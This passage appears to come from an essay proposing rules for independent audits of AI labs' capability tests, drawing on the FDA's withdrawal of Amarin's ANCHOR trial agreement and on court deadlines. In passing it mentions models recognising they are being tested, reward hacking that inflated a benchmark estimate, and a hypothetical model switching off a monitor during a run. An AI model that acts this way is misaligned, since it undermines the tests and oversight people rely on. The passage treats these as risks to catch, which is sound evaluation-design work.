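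- Doctors have fundamentally changed how they diagnose or treat the disease.
- The company's submission contained false statements or left out relevant facts.

If the company changes the endpoint or the patient group without the FDA's consent, the agency is no longer bound. An auditor should likewise be free to reconsider if the lab changes the model.

Before withdrawing, the division must write to the company with its reasons and offer a meeting, and it may consult outside experts. If it still decides to withdraw, the company gets another chance to meet and can then appeal to more senior officials. The FDA's main drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and withdrew from less than 1% of them. So a company can rely on an agreement, although the figure doesn't show how often the FDA refused approval for other reasons after a trial followed the plan.

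According to the guidance, the exception also allows the FDA to question an earlier agreement after a "reevaluation" of existing knowledge, even without new data. A regulator responsible for patients' safety may need this much freedom, but an auditor with the same freedom could withdraw from any test whose result it disliked. An audit agreement should therefore require late objections to rest on evidence that didn't exist, or that neither side had, when they signed.

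The drug company Amarin lost one of these agreements in 2013. Its fish-oil drug Vascepa was already on sale for people with very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin wanted approval for a much larger group, people whose triglycerides were between 200 and 499 milligrams per decilitre despite taking statins. The FDA agreed to the plan for a trial, ANCHOR, that would measure the change in triglycerides.

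The trial succeeded by that measure. Amarin announced in 2011 that Vascepa had met the main endpoint, according to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013). Amarin also reported significant improvements in several other blood measurements, including LDL cholesterol.

But doctors lower triglycerides in the hope of preventing heart attacks and strokes, and ANCHOR didn't measure those. On 16 October 2013, an FDA advisory panel declined to recommend the wider use. According to the headline of NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel* (2013), the panel wanted an outcomes trial first, one that counts events such as heart attacks. About two weeks later, Amarin disclosed that the FDA had withdrawn from the agreement. The agency no longer considered a change in triglycerides enough to show that a drug reduced cardiovascular risk in these patients. Amarin's shares fell 15% in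 early after-hours trading.

Amarin asked the FDA to reconsider. In January 2014 the division refused, and Amarin's shares fell another 24%, to $1.73. BioCentury's *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014) reports that, according to Amarin, the division again cited data from other studies. BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation PLC Takes Another Fall* adds that the division thought Amarin's material supported "testing the hypothesis" that Vascepa prevents cardiovascular events. ANCHOR had not tested that hypothesis. Amarin (2014) said it would appeal to the next level of the agency.

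Amarin's larger outcomes trial, REDUCE-IT, reported in 2018 that patients on the drug had about 25% fewer major cardiovascular events. In December 2019, the FDA approved a use of the drug based on that trial. This doesn't show that the agency was wrong in 2013, because ANCHOR could not have revealed the benefit.

Amarin still had a fair grievance. It had run the trial the FDA had agreed to, and the FDA withdrew from the agreement more than two years after the company announced success. If ANCHOR had failed, the agency would have had little reason to revisit the endpoint. But the FDA's reason came from outside the trial, so someone who had never seen ANCHOR's results could have raised the same objection. That makes the objection much more credible than one that depends on the results.

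Companies also had little guidance on when to expect a withdrawal. Earlier FDA guidance contained the same two exceptions, but Pink Sheet's *US FDA Special Protocol Assessment Draft Guidance Adds Biosimilars* says a draft revision issued after ANCHOR was the first to clarify when the agency may revoke an agreement.

An auditor's late objection should be as narrow as the FDA's, which didn't dispute that Vascepa lowered triglycerides, only what that meant for patients. If research shows halfway through an audit that a benchmark no longer predicts real hacking ability, the auditor should publish the score, mark the larger claim as unproven, not failed, and name the research that changed its mind. It should also stop relying on that benchmark in audits of other labs, just as the FDA tries to identify other agreements affected by the same scientific issue.

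### Deadlines, and what a late objection can achieve

An agreement can set a different deadline for each kind of objection, depending on when the parties could first have noticed the problem. For the six-week audit, the rules might be:

| Objection | Deadline | Most it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The test measures the wrong thing, or the harness is unfair | Before the final runs begin in week 3 | A change to the test |
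| The testers departed from the plan | Five working days after both sides receive the transcripts | A rerun of the affected attempts |
| The scoring is wrong | Five working days after both sides receive the transcripts | A blind review of every attempt |
| Nobody could have known about the problem earlier | Five working days after someone finds it | A move to the grey zone and one new batch |

The right-hand column matters more than the dates because it stops either side from reversing a pass or fail just by arguing about the method. In the invented audit, if the lab could use the last row to send 40% of outright fails to a second batch, a system at the dangerous level would eventually pass 6.4% of the time instead of 5.0%. If the auditor could do the same to 40% of outright passes, a system at the acceptable level would still pass 98% of the time. These effects are small enough to justify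 hearing objections that may be right.

The grey zone favours the auditor, because a lab has to hold back or add safeguards while it waits. Labs could complain about this, but it follows from putting the burden of proof on them. To limit the disadvantage, the agreement could allow each side one late objection of this kind and require the second batch to finish within a week.

Either side should also be able to ask for more time before a deadline passes. English courts treat such requests more leniently than excuses made afterwards. In a six-week audit, giving two extra days to someone who has received 530 long transcripts is usually better than getting a rushed objection.

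### Writing down the known weaknesses

Before the final runs, each side should list the weaknesses it already knows about. US courts do something similar with exhibits. Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2024), each side lists the documents it may use at trial, and the other normally has 14 days to object. A party that misses the deadline loses the objection unless the court excuses the delay for good cause. It can still object later that a document is irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial.

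For an audit, an entry should state the weakness, the check that would show how serious it is, and what follows from the result. An entry might read, "The model may recognise that it is in a test. If its reasoning mentions this in more than 20% of attempts, a pass moves to the grey zone." The auditor can then raise the problem after a pass without looking opportunistic.

A lab or auditor might list 50 vague doubts so that it can raise any objection later. Capping the list at ten entries, each with a number or an observable event, would prevent that. A side that knew of a weakness and left it off the list can still mention it in comments on the report, but can't use it to change the verdict. The neutral can make an exception if the weakness is so basic that the test no longer bears on the claim, for example if the test was run on the wrong model.

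### Rulings that don't reveal who benefits

A neutral who knows that the count is ten, and that one more exclusion would produce a pass, will struggle to consider only the scoring. The neutral should therefore rule before learning the total, and preferably without knowing which side raised the objection.

Even with the names removed, a request to discard a breach almost certainly came from the lab, so the clerk can rewrite the objection as a general question, such as "does an answer count as a breach if its code contains an error that stops it running?" The neutral answers, and the reviewers apply the answer to every attempt. A ruling that broken code doesn't count might remove two breaches and add one where the software had wrongly marked working code as broken.

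The clerk can also hold all objections until the deadline and pass them on together, with a few harmless invented ones mixed in. This makes it harder for the neutral to infer the result from how many objections the lab raised. If the neutral has already seen the scores, another panel member should rule on the objections.

### The same duties for both sides

A lab that is allowed to correct errors that count against it should also have to report errors in its favour. US litigants have a similar duty to correct a disclosure when they learn that it was materially incomplete or incorrect. In an audit, a lab that finds a missed breach while checking the scoring would have to tell the auditor. An auditor who finds that an attack succeeded only because of a bug in the auditor's own test harness would have to tell the lab.

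Neither the lab nor the auditor can easily prove that the other has kept this promise, but a public log of corrections would help. Suppose a lab reports eight errors over several audits, and correcting each one would improve its results. If errors were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of all eight corrections helping the lab would be one in 256. That would be a good reason to have someone else check the lab's next results, though it wouldn't prove concealment, because errors may not split evenly.

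The rules on costs should also apply equally to both sides. If a party raises an objection late when it could have raised it on time, and the objection fails, that party pays for the review. If the objection was correct and the other side opposed it without good reason, the other side pays. This follows the Court of Appeal's advice, and discourages an auditor from defending six obvious scoring errors because the lab reported them a day late.

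### Discoveries that nobody could have listed

Some problems appear only when someone reads the transcripts, such as the reward hacking that had roughly doubled METR's first time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4. A strict ban on late objections would have left that estimate in place. The testers could have listed cheating as a general risk in advance, but not the trick a model would find in a particular task.

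An agreement therefore needs an exception for problems discovered after the deadline. A party using the exception should have to show that a reasonable check before the deadline wouldn't have revealed the problem, and that it objected within five working days of the discovery. Logs of when each side's staff first opened a transcript can help show whether the party objected in time.

The neutral should then search beyond the attempts that one side has picked. If the lab finds three successes that involved cheating, reviewers should check all the successes for the same trick. They should also check the failures for correct solutions that were marked wrong because the task was broken, since the lab has no reason to look for those. The report can give the score before and after the corrections.

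A deadline should limit arguments about the verdict, but it should not stop anyone from reporting or acting on late evidence of danger. Suppose that in the final week, a reviewer looking for cheating finds that the model switched off a monitor during one of the runs. The registered claim was about something else, and the time for new tests has passed. The auditor should still be free to publish the finding at once. The lab should stop using the model internally until someone has worked out what happened, even if the model has already passed the registered test.
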